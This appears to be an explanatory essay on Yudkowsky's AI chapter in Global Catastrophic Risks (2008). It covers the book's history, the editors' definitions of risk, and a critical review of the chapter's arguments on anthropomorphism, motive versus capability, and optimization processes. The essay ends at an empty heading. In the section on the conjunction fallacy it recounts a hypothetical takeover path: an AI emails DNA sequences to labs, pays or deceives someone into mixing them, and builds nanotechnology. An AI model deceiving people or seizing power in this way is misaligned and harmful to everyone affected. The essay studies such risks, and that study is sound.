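# The AI chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008) and its academic reception

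## The book, the essay and the people behind them

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is a collection of 22 chapters on dangers that could seriously harm people all over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited it, and Oxford University Press published it. Most of the volume covers dangers that scientists and governments already studied, such as asteroids, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", the 38-page Chapter 15, covers one that few academics had taken up. In it Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small private institute, asks what would follow if somebody built a machine more intelligent than people, and how well-meaning builders might still get it disastrously wrong. His other chapter in the volume surveys the psychological errors people make when they judge large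 risks.

Three terms recur throughout. Bostrom and Ćirković loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and they suggest that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would clearly qualify. An existential risk is one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy a large part of its potential. Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI", with a capital F, to mean both an AI built to have motives that are reliably good for people and the techniques needed to build one.

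### From a visit in 2004 to a paperback in 2011

The book appeared four years after the project began. In the acknowledgements, Ćirković thanks the Oxford Colleges Hospitality Scheme and the Open Society Foundation of Belgrade for funding the 2004 stay in Oxford during which it started. This was before the founding of the Oxford institute that later presented the book as one of its early successes.

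Yudkowsky had drafts of both his chapters by June 2006 and kept revising them. The printed AI chapter describes researchers' attitude "at the time of this writing in 2007", and a footnote mentions a special issue of a journal on machine ethics that came out after he had finished the main text. The copy he put on his own website (Yudkowsky 2007) has a 2007 copyright date and is still labelled a draft. Anyone who read the essay online before 2008 therefore saw a text close to the published one but not identical to it.

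The hardback came out on 3 July 2008, at 576 pages and £25. The web page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives the number of leading experts as 26, while the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives it as 25. The difference is probably Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who wrote the foreword but no chapter. The book has biographies of 26 people, including him. The paperback followed on 29 September 2011, according to the bookseller's record in Schweitzer Online's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2011).

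### The editors and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom grew up in Sweden and took a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg. He then studied physics and computational neuroscience as a postgraduate, taught at Yale, and came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom spent what spare time he had corresponding with transhumanists, people who hope to radically improve human biology and lifespans. Bostrom introduced the concept of an existential risk in a paper he wrote in 2001. Ćirković worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and was professor of cosmology at the University of Novi Sad. His own chapter in the volume explains why a past without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody is around to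 observe a history in which the observers died out.

In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a new institute, which Bostrom named the Future of Humanity Institute, and covered a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first of them, recalls three salaried researchers besides the director in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Their first major project, with European Union money, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

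Sandberg counts the book among the key achievements of the institute's early period, along with a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk at which Yudkowsky spoke. He also says that AI risk, which members had discussed for years, was not then a core part of their academic research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began his own book on existential risk and its AI chapter outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. So when the editors took their AI chapter from outside the institute in 2008, its members had thought a good deal about the subject but published little on it.

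The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to the institute's closing statement, leading AI laboratories and government agencies were by then working on topics once studied at the margins of a single department.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's biography in the volume describes him as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit for full-time research on the very long-term challenges of AI. It lists two papers and "assorted informal essays on human rationality", and gives no degree or university post. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* article, he was mostly self-educated and had taken part in the Extropian group, an online transhumanist community. Bostrom had joined the same community in the 1990s, so editor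 and author shared a background well before Oxford University Press was involved.

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, began with an aim almost opposite to the one it became known for. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Some time between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that such a machine would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so, and the institute turned to that problem. Wikipedia dates the change to 2005, but the earlier date fits the evidence better, since Yudkowsky published a very long text on the problem in 2001. The institute planned at that stage to build such an AI safely and not just to warn about it. Its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine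 Intelligence Research Institute*, gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

That text was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he launched on 15 June 2001. He described it as a "near-book-length explanation", and it runs to some 280 pages with its glossary and list of common questions. Much of it discusses how an AI's goals might be structured, how the AI might detect its own mistakes, and how programmers might correct it. Yudkowsky defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. One passage takes up a sceptic's example, in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it converts the Solar System into computing equipment, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replies that the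 example works only because everyone who hears it can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly, and that the problem might be soluble if an AI could fully understand whatever lets people make that judgement.

Five years later, Yudkowsky wanted a shorter introduction. On 4 June 2006 he sent a message titled *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) to eight mailing lists and group addresses, most of them for transhumanists and people interested in general AI. He announced drafts of both his chapters for Bostrom's forthcoming volume and asked readers to report any gross mistakes while there was still time to fix them. He recommended reading the chapter on biases first. He called the AI chapter, then titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked that any links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to it instead.

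The announcement shows that the essay was meant from the start to serve two purposes. For Oxford it was a chapter in a survey of risks, and for the people on those lists it was a text to give newcomers in place of one seven times as long. This helps explain why it devotes so many pages to misunderstandings and so few to technical proposals. The fuller title came later, and the printed chapter explains it by arguing that people who underrate intelligence will miss the good AI could do, including its possible use against other existential risks, as well as the harm.

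Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has since become much more pessimistic. It now holds that human extinction is the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone works out how to give such a machine the right aims. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What AI could do then, and what it can do now

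The chapter's passing remarks give a fair idea of the technology of 2006 to 2008. Programs that proved mathematical theorems needed human guidance because the number of possible steps grew too fast for a machine to search alone. To show that a chip with 155 million transistors was correct, an engineer chose each intermediate step, one program produced a formal proof of it, and a second, simpler program checked the proof. AI systems could not speak fluently or write scientific papers. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many internal connections, had improved over decades of tinkering, but their users had no idea how a given network reached its decisions. Yudkowsky writes that the field had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to deliver. Ough writes that the "AI winter", a long period of low activity, eased in the early 2010s.

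By December 2026 most of those limits were gone. Large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, could hold a fluent conversation, write computer code and draft a scientific paper. AI could also prove hard theorems without an engineer choosing each step. Ough writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback underlies every major language model. In this method, people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Jan Leike helped create it after a period at Bostrom's institute. In 2023, according to MIRI, the success of OpenAI's conversational program ChatGPT set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk than there had been before. Researchers could still explain only parts of how a large network arrived at its answers.

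### The chapter in outline

Yudkowsky begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The first reason he gives is anthropomorphism. People expect any mind to resemble a human one, although human minds are only a tiny fraction of possible minds. Engineers can predict what a machine will do only if they choose a design they understand, and a mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly is a direct path to catastrophe. People also underrate intelligence because the word makes them compare Einstein with a dull person, when they should compare humans with mice. He distinguishes what an AI could do from what it would choose to do, and introduces the optimization process, a system that steers the future towards particular outcomes. He refuses to dismiss Friendly AI as impossible, but says its makers could fail by building something that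 does not work as they think, or by building what they intended when they intended the wrong thing. He argues that an AI able to improve its own design might become far more intelligent very suddenly, and that faster computers make AI easier to build without making it any easier to make Friendly. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person might soon acquire molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and with it the power to remake the world. He sorts strategies by whether they need cooperation from everyone, a majority or only a small group, and chooses one that needs only a small group, which is to make sure the first powerful AI is Friendly. He would like it to arrive before nanotechnology. He complains that AI researchers do not treat Friendliness as part of their problem and that their best techniques do not suit it. He ends by suggesting that humanity's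 real alternatives are to become smarter or to become extinct, and says that fallible people can succeed in building Friendly AI, but only once intelligence is no longer a mystery to them.

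## What the editors counted as a global catastrophic risk, and where they put AI

### How large a disaster had to be

Bostrom and Ćirković admit that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or causes $10 trillion in losses, even if it spares some region of the world completely, but not a major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. They leave the definition vague between those points and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Catastrophes on the larger scale have happened many times. Their very partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

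The editors describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its intensity (how badly) and its probability. Scope ranges from a single person to a locality, the whole globe, and finally every generation that could follow. Intensity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to terminal. A global catastrophic risk is one whose scope is at least global and whose intensity is at least endurable. Existential risks are the extreme case, where the harm is terminal and reaches all later generations.

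The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It killed at least 20 to 50 million people, well above the editors' threshold and more than the roughly 19 million who died directly in the First World War. But only 2 or 3% of those who fell ill died, and Bostrom and Ćirković classify it in their diagram as global in scope and endurable in intensity. Humanity recovered, and doctors could study what had happened. An existential catastrophe would allow no recovery or second attempt, so people would have to take every precaution in advance. The editors say that how much worse it would be than a very bad pandemic depends on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future, and philosophers disagree about that.

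Yudkowsky fears an existential disaster from AI, which makes AI fit awkwardly with the other risks in the book. The editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, study these risks together partly because many of them do harm in the same ways. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all cool the climate by filling the atmosphere with dust or soot, and many disasters would do much of their damage by breaking down social order. AI shares neither mechanism. Bostrom and Ćirković make the point about social order when they introduce the economist Robin Hanson's chapter on social collapse. With superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagines it, they write, people may be either completely safe or altogether doomed, with little chance of anything in between. The editors' other reasons for studying the risks together apply better to AI. All the risks compete for the same limited attention and money, and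 the same errors of judgement affect how people think about each of them.

### Three classes of risk

The editors sort the dangers into three classes, each with its own part of the book.

| Class | Subjects of the chapters |
|---|---|
| Risks from nature | Super-volcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and cosmic rays |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; pandemics; AI; physics experiments; social collapse |
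| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

Bostrom and Ćirković say the division is "for convenience only" and often fairly arbitrary. An earthquake is a natural event, but the number of deaths depends largely on where people build and how well. A nuclear bomb is a weapon, but wind and rain affect how many people its fallout kills. They put pandemics among the unintended consequences rather than under nature because how germs evolve and spread depends on how people live, trade and travel.

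The editors give no such explanation for AI, but one is easy to supply. "If the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake", Yudkowsky writes in his chapter on biases, and his AI chapter is mostly about well-meaning researchers who misunderstand what they are building. In the nanotechnology chapter, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder worry much more about intent. They expect that machinery able to build things atom by atom could let individuals, companies and states make weapons capable of killing everyone who lacks protection, and they think there is a fair chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane. The distinction is not sharp, since Phoenix and Treder also fear accidents and somebody could turn an AI into a weapon. But none of the five chapters on hostile acts is about AI, which the book treats as a problem of error and places between influenza and particle accelerators.

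### What the editors and Martin Rees wrote about AI

The editors' introduction gives AI about a page. Bostrom and Ćirković concede that AI, unlike pandemics, was neither an ongoing nor an imminent risk, and that it was not "as uncontroversially a serious cause for concern". But they write that, in the long term, building a general AI more capable than a human brain may be among humanity's greatest challenges, and arguably the greatest. They add that a friendly superintelligence might remove many of the other dangers in the book. In a later passage on nanotechnology, they say that the present risk from superintelligence is virtually zero, because nobody has built one, but that the future risk could be extremely severe.

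Most of the page restates Yudkowsky's argument and attributes it to him. The editors also separate the question of when machines might match people from the question of how fast they would improve afterwards. This distinction is useful to a sceptic, because somebody can believe that human-level AI is a long way off and still believe that vastly superhuman AI would soon follow it. The editors say that Yudkowsky gives an argument for taking a sudden leap seriously, but they do not say whether they find his case convincing.

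The editors' earlier remarks on method help the chapter more. Bostrom and Ćirković write that no rigorous statistics exist for many risks, so anyone who studies them must rely on plausibility, analogy and subjective judgement. Leaving such risks out, they argue, would be "misplaced scientism" and would mean ignoring many of the largest. They place risks on a continuum from easier to harder to analyse, rather than dividing them into scientific and speculative. They also count a danger as a risk if nobody can be sure it is absent. In their example, a person who does not know whether a cave contains a lion can be quite right to stay out, even if the cave is in fact empty.

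The sales page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* also treats AI like the other risks, listing "general artificial intelligence" in the same sentence as nuclear war, terrorism, global warming and biological weapons.

Rees was more guarded. Most of his foreword concerns nuclear weapons, climate change, the loss of species, and the possibility that a lone fanatic with biological or computing skills could cause a worldwide disaster. He calls threats of this last kind "not remotely futuristic" and expects people to face them within ten or twenty years. He turns to AI afterwards, when he considers the later decades of the century and beyond, alongside drugs that change human character and a "post-human era" that may be only centuries away. He gives it one question and one statement, that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention that humans need ever make". He then asks readers to keep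 their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction.

Rees allows that Yudkowsky's chapter may be worth reading, but he does not endorse it. In the sentence about the last invention, he does not even say that the machine would be dangerous. But Rees, who later helped to found a Cambridge centre for the study of such risks, says he once thought this kind of speculation irrelevant to practical policy and has changed his mind. He recommends that people treat catastrophes as they treat insurance, by multiplying the probability of each by its consequences. Yudkowsky describes consequences of AI on the largest possible scale but does not estimate their probability.

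### The evidence in four of the chapters

Scientists have a record of how often asteroids have hit Earth. The astronomer William Napier reports that about 170 impact structures were known by the end of 2004. Only 40 are useful for statistics, because they are more than 3 km wide, less than 250 million years old and dated to within 10 million years. Even this count needs correction, since erosion and sediment hide old craters. Napier estimates that geologists have found at most about 40% of those formed 100 million years ago. Telescope searches and orbital calculations provide separate checks. The editors explain that if impacts of a given size have come once in a thousand years on average, with no trend, the chance of one next year is about 0.1%. Astronomers could also improve on the record by finding the asteroids themselves. The Spaceguard survey, which cost NASA about $4 million a year,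 aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km by the end of 2008.

Researchers can study pandemics through past cases. Edwin Kilbourne, an influenza specialist, tabulates outbreaks from the Plague of Justinian in 541 to HIV/AIDS, with the cause and estimated deaths for each. He can compare how different microbes spread and kill, and he ranks influenza first among current threats because tiny droplets from the lungs can stay in the air for hours. He warns that the death rates are "notoriously unreliable", since nobody knows how many people caught each disease. The cases show what can happen and how, but they give only rough odds for the future.

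Analysts could calculate the likely damage from a nuclear war, but they had to judge its probability with near misses as a guide, because there had never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Bostrom and Ćirković report that there were about 26,000 nuclear weapons in 2007, down from 65,000 in 1986, and cite studies in which an all-out war kills 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even.

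AI had no comparable record of past disasters, stockpiles or close calls, because no machine of the relevant kind existed. Yudkowsky says that AI is probably the hardest of the book's risks to discuss, since nobody can consult actuarial statistics, as with asteroids, or calculate from a "precise, precisely confirmed model", as with physics disasters. In the next chapter, the physicist Frank Wilczek considers whether a particle accelerator could destroy the planet. Besides the theory, he can point to cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without doing such harm, often with far more energy than any planned accelerator would produce. There was no similar evidence about superintelligent machines, so Yudkowsky relied on analogies, such as the rise of human intelligence through evolution, and on general reasoning about what minds could be like.

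The editors also put bioterrorism and a global totalitarian regime at this end of the continuum, saying that nobody could rigorously calculate the chance of either. Some experts gave odds anyway. Graham Allison, who wrote a widely cited book on nuclear terrorism, offered to bet at 51 to 49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear strike within ten years unless governments took radical new steps. That figure is a personal judgement, but other people can dispute it, and Yudkowsky gives no comparable figure for AI.

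### Does missing evidence make a danger worse?

Yudkowsky turns this weakness into a reason for concern. The lack of statistics and models, he writes, "makes AI catastrophes more worrisome, not less". He gives the argument in three sentences, and it can be set out like this:

1. Records of past impacts allow people to assign asteroid strikes a small annual probability.
2. A well-confirmed theory allows people to rule out physics disasters, or to put a tiny upper limit on their probability.
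3. People can do neither of these things for AI.
4. Therefore the lack of such evidence makes an AI catastrophe more worrying.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. The missing evidence might have pointed either way, since a good theory of AI could have shown that disaster was likely or that it was next to impossible. The same reasoning would make people worry about any invented danger, since invented dangers have no statistics either. In a footnote two pages later, Yudkowsky himself warns against confusing a state of knowledge with a property of the thing itself. By that principle, his ignorance about AI does not make it any more likely to kill people.

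The argument also needs the premise that people have some independent reason to think the probability might be high. With that premise, missing evidence does matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists know the chance of a certain asteroid disaster is one in a million but cannot tell whether the chance of an AI disaster is one in ten or one in a billion. Anyone who gives even 1% credence to the higher figure should work with an overall chance of about one in a thousand (0.01 × 0.1), a thousand times that of the asteroid. But anyone who gives the higher figure only a one-in-a-million credence gets about one in ten million, a tenth of the asteroid's chance. The result depends on how seriously to take the higher figure, and since the missing statistics do not help with that, the reasons must come from the rest of Yudkowsky's chapter.

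Bostrom and Ćirković expect the completed Spaceguard survey to lower the estimated chance of a large asteroid impact considerably, unless it finds something heading for Earth. So part of the earlier estimate came from ignorance about what was up there. But scientists already knew from craters that large asteroids hit Earth from time to time, and could judge roughly how much concern an unsearched sky deserved, whereas they had no similar record for AI.

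A more modest version of the claim holds up. Nobody had statistics or models that could offer reassurance about AI, so a confident statement that it was safe had little support. Yudkowsky adds in the next paragraph that many cognitive biases grow stronger when information is sparse. That is a reason for caution about any conclusion, including an alarming one.

### The companion chapter on biases

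This is why Yudkowsky strongly recommends that people read his other chapter, the survey of biases, first. It mentions AI only a few times, and it helps the AI chapter mainly by weakening some common reasons for dismissing a danger. For instance, people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a human extinction. After engineers build dams that stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. When researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Readers who know this should put less trust in their intuition if extinction feels too remote to bother with, or doesn't feel much worse than a war.

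He applies two of the findings to AI. He complains that journalists who write about it bring up the *Terminator* films as if the films were a historical case that might repeat itself. He uses himself as an example of the affect heuristic, the habit of letting a general good or bad feeling decide a question. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After years of work on the details, he expected about the same benefits but had become worried, and the most promising technologies now seemed to him to carry the most difficult risks.

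The bias most relevant to his own argument is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains. In the best-known experiment, 88 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and ranked statements about her by probability. 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable.

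Yudkowsky describes another experiment, in which students could win $25 by choosing a sequence that then turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Among the choices were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of (1/3)⁴ × (2/3), or about 0.8%. The longer one also needs the extra green, which multiplies the probability by two-thirds, to about 0.5%. Yet 65% of the 125 students bet on the longer sequence, apparently because it has more green in it and so looks more typical of the die. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group estimated the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a second group gave a higher probability to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

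The error grows with the number of events involved. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 48%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 52%. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one fails. Yudkowsky infers that they underestimate the risk of human extinction, since any one of many causes would be enough.

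All this should make a reader suspicious of elaborate stories about AI, including the one in Yudkowsky's chapter. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that will make them, and finds somebody it can pay or deceive into mixing the results. It then directs the crude molecular machinery that forms and uses it to build something better. If each of these five steps had a 90% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole story would have a 59% chance. At 50% a step, it would have a 3% chance. Yudkowsky repeats the warning about the conjunction fallacy shortly before he tells the story. He presents it as one path he can imagine, and argues that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another.

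That is a fair defence of the story, but having many possible routes makes only one of the necessary conditions more likely. For the catastrophe to happen, somebody must build a general AI, its abilities must outrun human control, its goals must fail to take proper account of people, it must find some means of acting on the world, and nobody must stop it. Many routes help only with the fourth condition. If each of the five has an 80% chance, the overall chance is 33%, and at 50% each it is again 3%. Yudkowsky could reply that even a 3% chance of human extinction would be enormous. He could also reply that reassuring arguments often depend on several conditions too, as in his example of someone who says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one might be fatal. The conjunction fallacy therefore counts heavily against any particular story of how an AI takes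 over, and less heavily against the general argument. It would be sensible to estimate the probability of each condition, but Yudkowsky gives no numbers. He used to make a similar kind of estimate, a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, but in the chapter on biases he calls that forecast "complete gibberish".

In the chapter just before Yudkowsky's survey, James Hughes gives a warning that the survey omits. He describes how hopes of paradise and fears of apocalypse have followed similar patterns in many cultures for thousands of years, and he finds the same patterns in expectations about superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky distrusts this sort of diagnosis. Whether a machine's intelligence would rise slowly or very fast is "a technical question, not a matter of taste", he writes, and psychology cannot answer it. He is right, but by the same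 rule, the experiments in his survey showing that people neglect extinction do not show that AI would cause it. The survey also leaves out anthropomorphism, which he saves for the AI chapter.

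## Why human intuition misleads about AI, according to the chapter

Yudkowsky treats anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in nonhuman things, as the first obstacle to thinking clearly about AI. He traces this habit to the way genes spread through a species.

### Why people know only one kind of mind

Suppose an organ needs ten parts, each with its own gene, and half the members of a species carry each of these genes. If the genes are independent, the chance that one animal has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An animal with one of the genes has a 1 in 512 chance of having the other nine, so the gene rarely helps its owner and natural selection barely favours it. Even if 90% of the species carried each gene, only about 35% would have the whole organ.

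Complex organs must therefore evolve in stages. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until almost every animal has it, and only then can another gene that depends on it spread as well. By the time the organ is complete, nearly the whole species has it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, Yudkowsky writes, but both have wings. The rest of his argument can be set out like this:

1. In a species that reproduces sexually, complex machinery that depends on many genes must be nearly universal.
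2. The human mind is machinery of this kind, so people differ only in its details.
3. Every powerful intelligence that early humans met was another human.
4. People therefore evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in their place.
5. This works only on minds that resemble the mind of the person doing it.
6. An AI does not share people's evolutionary history, so nothing guarantees a resemblance.
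7. People who try it on an AI will still get answers, but they have no good reason to trust them.

For the second step, Yudkowsky cites research finding that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. People rarely notice how much they share. Anthropologists, for example, don't report as a discovery that a new tribe breathes air and tells stories. The argument depends most on the sixth step, which is only that nothing guarantees an AI will be like a person. This removes one reason to expect a resemblance without giving any reason to expect a difference.

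Yudkowsky thinks people attribute human ways of thinking to other things without noticing. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably saw her attractiveness as a fact about her rather than about himself, without ever reasoning that all minds work alike and that insects must therefore desire women. Biologists did something similar with natural selection until the 1960s. They asked what they would do in its place, expected it to produce pleasant results, and found elaborate reasons why it would. This is his best example, because the people who made the mistake were professionals and natural selection has no mind at all.

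### The experiment with God and a supercomputer

His experimental evidence comes from *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), by the Cornell University psychologists Barrett and Keil. They asked students what they believed about God and tested how they remembered stories about God. Of the 18 students who did both, 17 agreed that God knows everything, and 17 that God can do several mental activities at once. None of those who answered the question about location said that God is in only one place at a time.

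The students listened to eight taped stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy gets his leg stuck in a river and prays while God is answering another prayer in another part of the world. Before long, God pushes a rock aside and frees him. After each story, the students heard statements and had about two seconds to decide whether each one was in the story. One statement was that God had just finished answering the other prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't say that, and a God who can do many things at once wouldn't need to finish first. The students judged 86.2% of the ordinary statements correctly, but only 38.8% of the 22 that implied God had a human limitation.

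The wording of the stories might have caused these errors, so Barrett and Keil gave another 15 students the same stories with a computer called Uncomp in place of God. Uncomp was a computer from the year 4093 that the United Nations had built to keep the peace. Its tiny, fixed sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. It had no central processor and could do many things in many places at once. The students heard this description twice, and 14 of the 15 then got every question right in a quiz about it. Yet they were right about only 49.1% of the statements that implied human limitations, compared with 81.5% of the ordinary ones. Some remembered Uncomp moving around, although they had just answered that it couldn't.

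Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human will still picture it behaving like one. The experiment supports this less firmly than he suggests. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so 49.1% may partly reflect confusion. Barrett and Keil themselves thought the most likely explanation was that the description was too new and complicated to apply while listening. The statements also dealt with place, movement, attention and the senses, whereas Yudkowsky is mainly worried about motives. Uncomp was a poor test of assumptions about motives because its description already included a program for emotions and another for ethics.

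He also leaves out a second study, in which 81 students had the stories in print and unlimited time. Some read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings from another dimension, and could consult a description of the beings' powers. The table combines both studies. Each figure is a student's accuracy on the misleading statements divided by the same student's accuracy on ordinary ones, averaged over the group. A figure of 100% would mean that students made no more mistakes on the misleading statements than ordinary forgetting or carelessness would explain.

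| Character | Stories | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| God | heard | 45.1% |
| Uncomp | heard | 59.9% |
| Superman | read | 46.1% |
| God, with instructions to think of God as "radically different from a human" | read | 55.9% |
| God | read | 62.2% |
| God, after students rated God's powers | read | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | read | 92.5% |

Students almost stopped making the mistake when they could check each statement against a list of what the character could do. A general instruction to think of God as very different from a human had no significant effect. Barrett and Keil warn that slow reading is not like following a conversation, but forecasts about AI are mostly written slowly. Their results suggest that a forecaster should write down what is known about a particular system and test each prediction against it, because remembering that AI is alien may not help much.

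Later research on religion fits the general pattern. A review by Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) reports that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but far less in their automatic responses. In *Attributes of God* (2016), participants were more willing to attribute human psychological properties to God than human bodily ones. This finding slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument, since motives are psychological, but it concerns God, not computers.

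### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of every possible design for a mind. All of humanity fits in a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all living things, and the rest of the map contains nothing people have ever encountered. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman.

Living things resemble one another because evolution rarely replaces old parts. Humans and fruit flies share many of the genes that lay out an embryo's body. These genes persist because so many later genes depend on them that a mutation can leave a fly without a head. AI designers don't have this restriction, so Yudkowsky suggests that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

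Yudkowsky advises against claims about what all AIs will do, such as "AIs will attack us with robot armies" or "AIs will cure cancer," because they treat AI as a single species. There is also a mathematical reason for caution, since no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it does something as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer doesn't need to know whether bridges in general can hold 30 tons, only how to design one that can. Yudkowsky argues that people should find and build one particular powerful AI whose good effects they can justifiably predict.

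### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. In his example, someone argues that a superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion also requires the machine to have a motive to bake them, which the argument leaves out.

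Yudkowsky finds that people on both sides of the debate infer what an AI would do from what it could do. Some oppose building a powerful AI because it could overwhelm all resistance and wipe out humanity. Others support building one because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both groups leave out the premise that the AI would decide to do these things. He finds the same gap in the prediction that AI will take over every job, leaving people to starve or watch television.

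Yudkowsky says these arguments are fallacious only when they give no reason to expect the AI to have the motive they assume. His own fear of catastrophe needs such a reason as much as other people's hopes do. Greater intelligence is not enough of a reason if, as Bostrom argued in his 2012 orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

The examples also assume that the AI acts on aims of its own. If a drug company tells an obedient machine to look for a cure, the company supplies the missing motive and the hopeful argument holds. A fearful argument also holds if the person giving the orders wants to do harm. But Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably does what people ask.

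### Optimization processes

After separating ability from motive, Yudkowsky admits that this division is a human way of looking at things, since natural selection produces eyes and wings without having motives. He therefore introduces a broader term, "optimization process," for any system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities and so has consistent effects on the world.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. If the route had 20 junctions with three choices at each, there would be about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible sequences of turns, and very few would lead to the airport. His other example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost every way of arranging its atoms would give a heap of junk, and only a tiny fraction would give a working car.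 Some of those cars would be faster and safer than the Corolla, so its design isn't optimal, but its designers still had to find one of the few arrangements that work.

This is a useful way to think about a machine more capable than oneself, because an observer may foresee the result without being clever enough to foresee the steps. It also avoids arguments about whether machines have feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares still use the idea in the online resources for Chapter 3 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when it meets obstacles, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

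But an observer has to know the target first. Yudkowsky knew where his friend was going because the friend had offered to take him there. People can work out what a Corolla is for because they know why other people want cars, and Yudkowsky concedes that his account of the car depends on this assumption. With an unfamiliar AI, nobody knows the target. The new term describes the problem without referring to human psychology, but it doesn't solve it.

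### Which minds will people build?

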